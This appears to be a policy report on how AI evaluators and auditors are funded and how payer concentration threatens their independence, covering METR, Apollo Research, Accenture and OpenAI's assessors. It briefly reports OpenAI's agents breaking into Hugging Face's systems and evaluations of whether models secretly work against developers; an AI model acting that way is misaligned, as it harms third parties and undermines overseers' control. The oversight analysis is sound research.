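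The fee protects the body that checks the auditors but not the auditors themselves, because each company still hires and pays its own auditor and can replace one that is too strict.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would make it riskier for an auditor to hide an AI company's failings, but the company could still drop an auditor that reported them. The paper therefore also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

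### Meta's trust for its Oversight Board

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about which posts to remove from Facebook and Instagram. Meta also provides almost all of the Board's money. In 2019, it committed $130 million to a trust that funds the Board.

The trust's founding agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), bars the company from taking back money it has given. If the trust can no longer serve its purpose, the remaining money goes to organizations that protect free expression. A company owned by the trust employs the Board's members and can't end a member's contract without the trustees' consent.

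Meta therefore provides close to 100% of the funding, but it can't punish the Board for a ruling by withdrawing past contributions. It can refuse to give more, since the agreement required further contributions only if the trust couldn't afford certain insurance during its first few months.

So far Meta has chosen to keep funding the Board. In 2022 it committed another $150 million over three years, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). In 2026 it added enough to keep the Board running through 2028, the Board's co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. The new funding was $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, which cites Reuters, among others. That is less than a tenth of the 2022 commitment, although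 the trust may still have had money left from earlier contributions.

Meta's power over the Board therefore grows as the money runs down. Suppose an overseer spends $40 million a year and its trust holds $120 million. It could keep working for three years even if its only payer gave nothing more. When the trust falls to $20 million, the overseer has six months to secure a new contribution, and a harsh ruling against the payer could put that contribution at risk. An observer should record how many months of spending the committed money covers, along with the payer's share of the funding.

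Meta also has some influence over the trustees. Under the 2019 agreement, it appoints the individual trustees and can make them resign at the end of a five-year term without giving a reason. They were to receive $200,000 a year, so a second term would be worth $1 million. A trustee who wants another term has a reason to please Meta. The trust reviews the Board's budget and formally appoints and removes its members, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019).

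The Board also relies on Meta to ask for its advice. In May 2022, Meta withdrew a request for guidance on moderating posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, a decision the Board called "disappointing". Meta could withdraw such requests no matter how the Board was funded.

### A proposed fund for AI verification

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a compulsory pooled fund for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. It would work as follows:

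1. A law would require AI companies to pay a fee in advance. The fee would depend on the expected work, including how many families of models a company has and how hard they are to assess.
2. A fund administrator would collect the money. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would have a role in governing it, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees.
3. The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. They would pay for evaluations, a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, grants for new methods and new evaluators, public reports, and administration.
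4. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. An independent committee would oversee the assignments, and bids would compete on price only if they met the technical requirements. The company could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose one.
5. The administrator would pay the IVO in stages, such as when it delivered its evidence and its final report. The payment wouldn't depend on what the IVO found, and the administrator wouldn't need to see the findings.

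An AI company could no longer punish an honest evaluator by hiring another one, so *d* in the break-even formula would fall.

The plan has two possible weaknesses compared with the Gujarat experiment. First, a committee would choose the IVOs, so the IVOs might try to please its members. A pure lottery wouldn't work well for AI, because it could assign hacking experts to test a tutoring app. But the committee could hold a lottery among qualified bidders.

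Second, the reserve would pay for repeat tests only when documented risks or evidence justified them. Random checks are a better deterrent, because an evaluator can't predict which reports will be checked again. The body that licenses IVOs would review their work periodically, which might partly make up for the weaker deterrent.

Many of the institutions in the plan, including the fund administrator, don't exist yet. AI companies could set up a simpler fund without waiting for a law. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company at the time. The fund would select and pay the assessors. But if contributions were voluntary, a company could stop paying after a bad report, and every assessor would lose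 funding.

### When the fund depends on a few companies

Even a compulsory fund might get most of its money from three or four companies. Suppose four AI companies pay $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million into a fund that supplies 90% of an evaluator's revenue. None of them pays the evaluator directly, so the evaluator's largest-payer share appears to be zero. Tracing the money through the fund shows that the largest company supplies 36% of the evaluator's revenue. The fund's HHI is 0.30, equivalent to 3.3 equal payers.

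The evaluator should publish the direct and the traced figures separately. A company that supplies 36% of the evaluator's income through the fund has less power over it than one that pays that share directly, because the company can't cut off one evaluator over one report. But it can lobby the legislature to shrink the whole fund.

If the legislature cut this fund's budget and fees by a quarter, the largest company would save $10 million a year. If 500 companies shared the cost equally, each would save only $50,000, barely enough to pay a lobbyist. Four companies can also coordinate more easily than 500. Stigler's conjecture that concentrated industries put more resources into political campaigns therefore also applies to a pooled fund.

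A smaller budget would hurt strict and lenient evaluators alike, so an evaluator would gain little by softening a single report. The people who run the fund might be more tempted to steer work toward lenient evaluators if they thought harsh reports would provoke the companies into lobbying. Observers could check for this by comparing how much new work evaluators get after harsh reports and after favorable ones about similar systems.

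More payers would make the fund less dependent on its largest payer. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that companies using AI also contribute as the market grows. If 1,000 of them paid $100,000 each, the fund would double to $200 million and the largest AI company's share would fall from 40% to 20%.

An equal government contribution would have the same effect on the share. One precedent is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. But the AI companies could lobby against the government's contribution too, especially if the legislature had to approve it every year. They would have a harder time cutting a fee that stayed in force until the legislature voted to change it.

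## Who pays AI evaluators and auditors today

Some AI evaluators are funded by donations, and others charge the companies whose models they test. Evaluators don't yet have a pooled fund to draw on. Outsiders usually can't calculate what share of an evaluator's income comes from its largest payer, but the evaluator's published figures sometimes give an upper or lower limit.

The question became more urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC (2026), but nobody had settled who would pay for it. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

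### METR's donations and free tokens

METR, a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff, states on its website that it relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It names more than a dozen supporters, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, but does not say how much each gave. A contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income.

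Three figures for METR's funding are public. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a grant of about $17 million in October 2024. According to CNBC, METR's most recent tax filing shows contributions of $13.6 million for all of 2024. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

These figures don't show any donor's share. The Audacious Project's grant was larger than all the contributions METR reported for 2024, so METR must have counted at least some of it in another year. The $71 million in commitments may also cover several years of work. If it covers three, it comes to about $24 million a year. One news report doubled the $71 million to get an annual income of $142 million, which assumes that METR will keep raising money at the same pace. A much lower figure is more plausible, because in its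 *November 2025 progress report* (2025) METR asked for only about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026.

If its statement is accurate, METR receives no cash from AI companies. They do give it free tokens, which METR calls "significant" and uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint from the New York Times, describes the credits as given in exchange for help with testing. Under the rules for in-kind support, tokens that METR would otherwise have to buy should be counted as support.

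METR does not give a value for the tokens it receives from AI companies, but it can be roughly estimated. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens a day. If 40 people at METR used as much for 250 days a year, their tokens would be worth $6 million, or 20% of METR's revenue when added to its $24 million in cash. The largest-payer share would be 20% if one lab provided all the tokens and 4% if the five companies that METR names provided equal amounts. METR's staff may use far more or far less than OpenAI's, so no one can know whether a lab exceeds 10% unless METR publishes the real value.

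METR treats the tokens as a conflict of interest. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it wrote that free use of AI products and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies." It also disclosed that it shares a research center with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project the disclosure covered had close friends or relations at the companies.

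AVERI, an institute that audits AI companies, similarly refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Refusing the labs' money is expensive for METR, which has to pay its staff from donations. METR's Elizabeth Barnes has written that the organization must compete with the labs for staff, because following their increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work there.

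### Donors with a stake in AI companies

METR doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. The rule doesn't mention former employees, outside investors or foundations that own shares in AI companies.

In September 2026 a Substack writer, Kevin Bass, claimed that METR relies on money of this kind. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Bass argued that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic stake helps fund the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and that both support METR. Protos has not verified the claim. METR's list of supporters includes neither organization, although it ends with "many others". Moskovitz has said that his Anthropic shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has written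 that the shares didn't go to Coefficient Giving.

The size of the stake gives a rough idea of how much it could matter if Bass were right. Forbes put it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't mention Anthropic by name. If the foundation held the whole stake on top of those assets, Anthropic would make up about 43% of its wealth. A harsh METR report that cut Anthropic's value by 20% would then cost the foundation about 9% of its wealth. If the foundation cut its grants by the same proportion, METR would lose little, and Anthropic's managers couldn't order a larger cut.

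Donors' financial ties to AI companies could matter more for the whole field than for any one report. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that worked with METR on a review of OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Stan expects the next large round of AI safety funding to depend on AI companies selling shares to the public. If so, many evaluators' donors could gain or lose from the same few share prices, and a bad finding would hurt those donors most if it came out just before a sale. Counting each donor as a separate source would then make the evaluators' funding look more diversified than it is.

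AI companies may also become donors through funds they create. Anthropic is committing some of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, whose stake will increase as the company grows. If that fund gave money to an evaluator, an analyst would need to find out who controls its grants before counting it as a payer separate from Anthropic.

### Accenture and Faculty

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Faculty, a part of Accenture that specializes in AI. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for their work, according to CNBC. The two companies had already formed a joint business group in December 2025. Anthropic said at the time that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. The companies also planned to sell a joint product for software teams and invest together in a center for designing new products.

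The companies have not announced the evaluation fee. The nearest public number is their expected spending on AI safety. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. Even if Anthropic's entire $200 million went to Accenture, it would make up only 0.3% of the firm's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue, about half the share of Arthur Andersen's revenue that came from Enron.

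Anthropic's share of Faculty's revenue could be much larger. If Faculty earns $80 million a year from everyone else, Anthropic would account for 20% of its revenue with a $20 million contract and 71% with a $200 million contract. The share would be close to 100% for the team that works inside Anthropic. But the best argument for using a firm of Accenture's size is that it could easily move the team to other work if Anthropic ended the contract.

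But the fee may be the smaller part of what Accenture could lose. Clients also pay Accenture to install Claude, and a ledger of Anthropic's payments would omit that income. If a tenth of the 30,000 trained staff worked full time on Claude projects and each brought in $100,000 a year, those projects would be worth $300 million a year. Anthropic could put this income at risk by favoring another consulting firm. Even if Anthropic didn't retaliate, a damaging report could put the income at risk because Accenture's clients might stop wanting Claude.

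Accenture could treat its revenue from Claude projects the way the international accountants' code treats fees from referred clients, by adding it up and reporting the total next to Anthropic's fees.

In an open letter, evaluators objected to this kind of tie. According to Tom's Guide, they argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the letter, according to Reuters. The letter also calls for evaluators to control their own findings, for broad access to the labs and for protection from retaliation.

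Anthropic argues that it should pay directly because the work is urgent and there is no settled system for funding it. In a post quoted by CNBC, it said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Urgency is a reasonable argument against delaying embedded evaluation until a fund exists, since a fund could take years to set up. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a business partner when it was already talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to pilot parts of the same work with their own money.

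Anthropic might reply that small nonprofits don't have enough staff. Accenture also has a reason to want accurate findings, because its clients would blame it if a Claude system it had installed went badly wrong. But Accenture could satisfy those clients by fixing problems quietly, which wouldn't help a public that relies on its reports.

NPR notes that the two companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict. Accenture could answer part of the objection by publishing the share of Faculty's revenue that comes from Anthropic and saying whether anyone who supervises the embedded team also earns bonuses from the joint business group.

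### The four assessors at OpenAI

Coverage of OpenAI's assessors also omits their fees. ITPro and Mother Jones describe what each assessor will examine but don't report any payments. More is known about how long the work will last and what might follow it, mostly from announcements quoted on the blog thezvi.

| Assessor | First assignment | Known about payment | What OpenAI could offer later |
|---|---|---|---|
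| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, to check whether models could secretly work against their developers | Usually charges market rates | New contracts |
| METR | A search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | Takes no money from AI companies, but uses free tokens | A second assessment, if both sides agree on its scope |
| Transluce | Six weeks, to check OpenAI's own alignment tests | No fee reported | About eight more weeks in early 2027, with broader access |
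| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | No fee reported | New contracts, or a purchase of the company |

OpenAI has paid outside testers. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company, OpenAI's general policy is to compensate assessors with either funding or subsidized computing. An assessor that takes only subsidized computing could therefore still depend financially on OpenAI.

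Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that AI evaluation should follow the model of established industries, where evaluators receive fair pay. It generally asks for the market rate and refuses any payment that depends on the result. Beyond its contracts, it also refuses grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This makes its accounts easier to read, because all the money it receives from a lab should appear as fees. But a fixed fee doesn't protect Apollo from losing the next contract, the loss that the break-even formula measures.

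Six people working on the OpenAI assignment for four months is two person-years of work. If a person-year costs $500,000 including overheads, the assignment would be worth roughly $1 million. Apollo would then need total revenue of at least $6.7 million that year to keep OpenAI's share below 15%, assuming it had no other contracts with the company.

Transluce is a nonprofit, so it will probably publish some financial totals, but they may come too late to help. As of October 2026, METR's most recent tax filing covered 2024, before most of its growth. With the same delay, Transluce's 2026 income would become public in 2028, long after its second assessment of OpenAI is due to end.

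The largest sum at stake for Goodfire may have been an acquisition price rather than a fee. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Still, its owners know that one of the organizations it assesses might pay billions for it, and OpenAI may be less likely to make another offer after a hostile report. Goodfire also works more like a consultant than the others do, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some of what it learns.

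### Access, publication and renewal

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the report it wrote with Redwood on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The two nonprofits still depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI first planned to host the researchers for two days, then extended this to six days over three visits, according to Reuters. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

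METR and Redwood said they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information. The researchers stood by their findings and said the report left out nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said their worry that the report might deter AI companies from inviting in outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

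This is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company that doesn't pay it, though it doesn't show that the report was too lenient. The researchers wanted future investigations to happen and weren't protecting income, but a sincere wish to keep doing useful work may be harder to resist than a fee.

Access can be concentrated in the same way as revenue. From October 2025 to 5 November 2026, METR's list of updates includes ten reviews that each cover one company's models, risk reports or monitoring, seven for Anthropic and three for OpenAI. Counting each review equally gives an HHI of 0.58, or about 1.7 effective providers of access. This count is crude because it ignores differences in the reviews' size and leaves out joint projects such as METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all provided access. Still, if Anthropic stopped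 cooperating, METR would lose no cash but would lose most of the reviews on that list.

The labs also negotiate over what evaluators may publish. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. The new firms would seem to include Faculty, in which case the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic would also have the least control over its reports.

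OpenAI told Reuters that it doesn't seek to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. A lab with this control over teams and interviews can influence a report before anyone writes it.

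Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC or wrote publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that account. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe the two may tell evaluators less.

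One safeguard under discussion would increase payer concentration. To protect their trade secrets, the labs have considered barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, one of Reuters' sources said. If the rule applied to a whole firm, a small evaluator that charges for its work would get all of its lab revenue from one company, so its HHI over industry money would be 1. If the rule applied only to individual staff, the firm could work for several labs with separate teams, but each embedded team's income would still depend on one lab.

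The prospect of renewal gives a lab influence over an evaluator even when the current contract is secure. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. A careful evaluator would strongly want this broader access because the first assignment is so limited. OpenAI could withdraw the offer without breaking any contract.

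*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record such arrangements by asking separately who controls an evaluation's design and who controls the computing, data, funding and model access it needs. The paper counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control during the funded period, because the donor can't withdraw it at will, but counts a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. In the twelve African evaluation projects it covers, evaluators who designed the tests without controlling these resources were never more than partly independent. By this method, METR's grants and its tokens would get different ratings even if they were worth the same.

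### What current rules require evaluators to disclose

The main standard for evaluators is AEF-1, which several organizations have adopted voluntarily. It covers the disclosure of conflicts of interest, whether an evaluation had enough access, time and other resources, and whether the evaluator controlled its own analysis. NPR and Adan and colleagues both describe the standard, but neither mentions a share of revenue from a client above which an evaluator would have a duty.

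AEF-1 disclosures can still show how little bargaining power an evaluator had, which a funding figure wouldn't reveal. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, and noted that, according to the standard, an evaluator often needs at least 20.

Governments have begun to write rules too, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes.

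| Rule | What it asks for | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Disclosure of testing conditions and conflicts of interest | Evaluators that adopt it |
| California SB 813 | Proof of expertise, independence and documented methods | Organizations that want state designation as IVOs, by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration with the state | AI auditors, by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit by qualified professionals | Large frontier AI developers, from 2028 |
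| White House accord | Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator | Six companies, voluntarily |

*Key Institutional Considerations* describes the three state laws and doesn't mention a limit on one client's share of revenue in any of them. SB 813 comes closest, because California's Government Operations Agency will have to decide what counts as independence. The agency could ask applicants for a full ledger without a change in the law. But SB 813 doesn't require AI companies to hire a designated IVO, so a company that disliked strict conditions could use another evaluator.

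Illinois requires an audit, so a developer cannot avoid paying an auditor. But the developer can still threaten to replace that auditor with another.

The one-page White House accord of September 2026 doesn't specify how the reviews should work, according to Reuters, and CNBC reports that their funding is still an open question. A company could therefore cite the accord when hiring an evaluator that gets most of its income from that company. OpenAI has said that its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord.

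The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require large developers to be assessed by licensed IVOs every six months. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft its language, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could become dependent on the labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing might prevent the worst of this, but compulsory assessments would also bring evaluators more money from the labs. Suppose an evaluator with $24 million a year in donations begins assessing four labs twice a year for $3 million per assessment. Its industry funding share would rise from zero to 50%, and each lab would supply 12.5% of its revenue.

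Epoch AI's *Our funding* is a practical model for disclosure. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, lists each donation of $70,000 or more with the donor, month and amount. The entries for Coefficient Giving add up to about $26.1 million in the first ten months of 2026. If an AI evaluator published a similar list that included the fees labs pay and the replacement cost of the tokens they provide, along with its total revenue, readers could calculate its largest-payer share.

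## Tracking the measure when AI-run organizations become payers

The AI-run organizations that journalists have described so far are small experiments, and none could supply much of an overseer's revenue, so claims about how large ones would behave are conjecture. But a fast-growing payer's share of revenue is calculated the same way whoever runs it, and a handful of ordinary companies already pay a large part of Ireland's taxes.

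### AI-run organizations in 2026

The startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and told it to run a profitable shop in San Francisco. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, but Andon's founders signed the lease, and Andon Labs formally employs the workers (SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026)). If Luna had spent its whole $100,000 on tests from the invented evaluator, that would have been about 0.5% of the evaluator's revenue.

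Other experiments with AI-run businesses are no bigger. An AI agent named Mona runs a café in Stockholm that makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, the tokens Mona uses cost as much as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). In July 2026, a startup called Skyfall AI said it would spend up to $1 million to buy a small online business and let its AI run much of it (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*).

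These losses are weak evidence about what AI systems will be able to do later. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon's founders opened the shop to find out where Luna fails and didn't expect it to make much money. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, told Fortune (2026) that he doesn't think humans could do much better than the AI that runs his company's vending machine at Anthropic's office. He has an interest in saying so, and a vending machine is a much simpler business than a shop.

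Lawmakers are considering companies with no human managers. Delaware's draft law would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that is managed by an AI agent and does not need directors or employees, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). The company would need one owner, either a person or another company. The bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027 and would start with a 30-month trial. Argentina's president sent the Senate a draft law with a similar purpose in May 2026 (PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026)).

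An observer shouldn't wait for these laws, because a large company that already pays overseers could hand its purchasing to AI agents without changing its legal form. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of firms, those where AI leads operations and people step in selectively, and those where people provide only high-level oversight. Either kind could be an AI-run payer. The observer needs to know whether an AI system picks the overseer and approves the payment.

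### If institutions stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and officials. If AI systems did most of the work and earned most of the money, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if nobody planned the change. Competition would push companies in this direction, because companies that insisted on close human supervision could lose business to those that let AI systems choose suppliers and investments.

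The paper is about economies, cultures and states, but its argument extends to overseers. A certifier with a thousand human-run clients has to satisfy the people who run them, but if AI-run firms supplied half its revenue, it would also have to satisfy those firms' purchasing systems. These systems might choose the certifier that is cheapest, fastest or most likely to give a pass. They might also choose a strict one, since an AI system with firm instructions to obey the law could be a better client than a manager whose bonus depends on a certificate. Nobody has enough experience with such clients to know which is more likely.

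*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI-run firms keep losing money as Luna has, overseers will never depend on them, which is a reason to measure the change instead of assuming it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major company decisions they make. An overseer could easily contribute one such figure by publishing the share of its revenue that comes from payers whose AI systems chose it.

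### How quickly a small payer can become dominant

Suppose one payer supplies $3 of every $100 an overseer receives at the current rate of payment. The payer's fees grow tenfold a year, and all other revenue stays flat. After one year, the payer provides $30 out of $127, or 24%. After two years, it provides $300 out of $397, or 76%.

If *s* is the payer's share today, *g* is the factor by which its payments grow each year and *h* is the factor for everyone else's, its share after *t* years is:

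*sgᵗ* / (*sgᵗ* + (1 − *s*)*hᵗ*)

An overseer could slow this change, but not stop it, by finding other income. If the rest of its revenue doubled every year, the payer's share would still reach 13% after one year and 44% after two.

The table shows slower growth from the same 3%, with all other revenue flat.

| Payer's fees each year | Share after one year | Share after two years | Time to reach 15% |
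|---|---|---|---|
| Grow by half | 4.4% | 6.5% | 52 months |
| Double | 5.8% | 11% | 30 months |
| Triple | 8.5% | 22% | 19 months |
| Grow tenfold | 24% | 76% | 9 months |

Tenfold growth is used here as a stress test rather than a forecast. By comparison, the ten companies that paid the most corporation tax in Ireland in 2025 had raised their combined payments by about 29% a year since 2021, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026) from Revenue, the Irish tax authority. An evaluator that started with $20 million a year would also find tenfold growth hard to absorb, because its revenue would reach $79 million within two years and it would need far more staff. It could turn down some of the work, but if it accepted, most of the new employees' jobs would depend on one payer.

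The evaluator would know about this in advance, because it has to sign contracts and hire people before the money arrives. Outsiders who rely on annual accounts would learn of it too late. Suppose the payer's fees grow steadily through the year at the tenfold rate. The accounts would show the payer's share of revenue as 11%, because they combine small payments from January with large ones from December. By the end of December, the payer would already supply 24% of current revenue. If the evaluator published its accounts nine months later, the share would have reached 63% by then.

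At the same rate of growth, a payer just below 15% at one check would be at 24% if the next check came three months later, but only at 18% if it came one month later. A fast-growing payer therefore justifies monthly checks, while quarterly checks are enough for a payer whose fees double each year.

Monthly figures can mislead if they count money in the month it arrives. Ireland collected €10 billion in corporation tax in November 2025 and only €90 million in January, mainly because of payment deadlines. An overseer should therefore spread each fee over the period of the work it covers, in monthly reports too.

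### Ten payers that act as one

AI-run organizations could also become dominant as a group without any single payer looking large. Suppose ten AI-run firms each supply 5% of an overseer's revenue. Each adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the HHI, so together they add 0.025. If all ten would leave after the same harsh report, the overseer could lose half its revenue, just as it could with a single payer supplying 50%, but that single payer would add 0.25 to the HHI.

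The difference affects the overseer's incentives. In the first break-even example, reporting a problem cost the overseer less than hiding it if the payer was below 5.9%. Each firm is below that level, but a report that drove away all ten would cost far more than hiding the problem. Such a report is plausible if the firms share software, because one finding about it would apply to all of them.

Counting two payers as one raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares. If the two act alike only some of the time, an analyst can add just a fraction of that amount. Call the fraction *r*, their similarity, with 0 for payers that decide independently and 1 for payers that always act together. The index for coordinated payers is then:

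Σ*sᵢ*² + 2Σ*rᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ*

The first sum is the ordinary HHI, and the second covers every pair of different payers. Ten firms make 45 pairs. Each pair adds 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × *r*, or 0.005*r*, so all the pairs together add 0.225*r*. If the similarity *r* is 0.6, the pairs add 0.135, which brings the total for the ten firms to 0.16.

| Similarity of each pair | Amount the ten firms add to the index | Number of independent, equal firms that would be as concentrated |
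|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

The best choice for *r* is the correlation between two payers' decisions to leave. With this choice, the variance of the overseer's lost revenue is proportional to the index if every payer is equally likely to leave. For example, suppose each of the ten firms has a 10% chance of leaving this year. The overseer loses an average of 5% of its revenue whether or not they coordinate. But the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion if they decide independently and one in ten if they always act together.

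The index also makes splitting into smaller firms less useful to a payer that wants to look small. If the ten firms became 1,000 firms with the same combined revenue and the same similarity of 0.6, their part of the ordinary HHI would fall from 0.025 to 0.00025, while the coordinated index would fall only from 0.16 to 0.15.

### The common-ownership index

Economists have a similar index, the modified HHI, for competing companies with the same shareholders. The ordinary HHI assumes that companies act independently, so it tends to understate the danger when they don't (Estache, Katte and Kieffer, 2022). The modified HHI adds an amount for common ownership. It grew out of *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000), which developed a general framework for measuring the effects of partial ownership.

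*A Simple Index of Common Ownership* (2019) gives the formula. For each pair of companies *j* and *k*, it multiplies their market shares by this weight:

Σ*γᵢⱼβᵢₖ* / Σ*γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ*

Both sums run over all investors *i*. *β* is an investor's share of a company's stock, and *γ* is the investor's share of control over it. The weight measures how much the investors who control company *j* gain from company *k*'s profits, compared with what they gain from *j*'s own.

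The weight depends heavily on who owns the rest of the stock. Suppose one investor holds 20% of the shares and votes in each of two companies. If a second investor owns the other 80% of one company and a third owns the other 80% of the other, the weight is only 0.06. If thousands of tiny shareholders own the other 80% of each, the weight is close to 1, because the formula assumes that managers serve shareholders in proportion to their votes, and each tiny shareholder has hardly any.

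That assumption may be reasonable for decisions about prices but is less useful for an overseer. A fund with 20% of two companies may have no say in which auditor either one hires. Two AI-run firms with no investors in common would get a weight of zero even if the same software made their decisions. The weight can also differ in the two directions, and it can exceed 1 when an investor controls one company but owns more of the other. A correlation between two payers' decisions to leave is the same in both directions and cannot exceed 1, but an analyst has to estimate it.

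### Estimating how alike payers act

Ownership is the easiest place to start. Two firms with the same controlling owner belong to one payer group, so their similarity is 1. A firm without human managers may still have an owner who is easy to find. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that ultimate authority over a company without a board still rests with its owners, so existing rules for assigning income and liability can follow the chain of ownership. Under Delaware's draft, an observer could ask each AI company for its owner's name. The paper also warns that self-executing programs can create further autonomous tools without instructions from a person or a human-run company. An observer might find no owner behind such a payer.

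Firms with different owners can run on the same AI model, such as the version of Anthropic's Claude that Luna uses. A shared model might lead many firms to react the same way to a harsh report. The size of this effect is unknown, because each firm's instructions, budget and past dealings with the overseer also influence its decisions. An analyst should treat a shared model as a reason to investigate, without assuming a fixed degree of similarity between the firms.

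Clients' reliance on the same model deserves particular attention when the evaluator also oversees that model's developer. Suppose ten of the evaluator's clients let Lab A's model choose their suppliers. Lab A doesn't own these clients and may never try to influence them, but an update to its model could change all ten decisions at once. The evaluator should list the ten clients' combined share of its revenue next to Lab A's own share.

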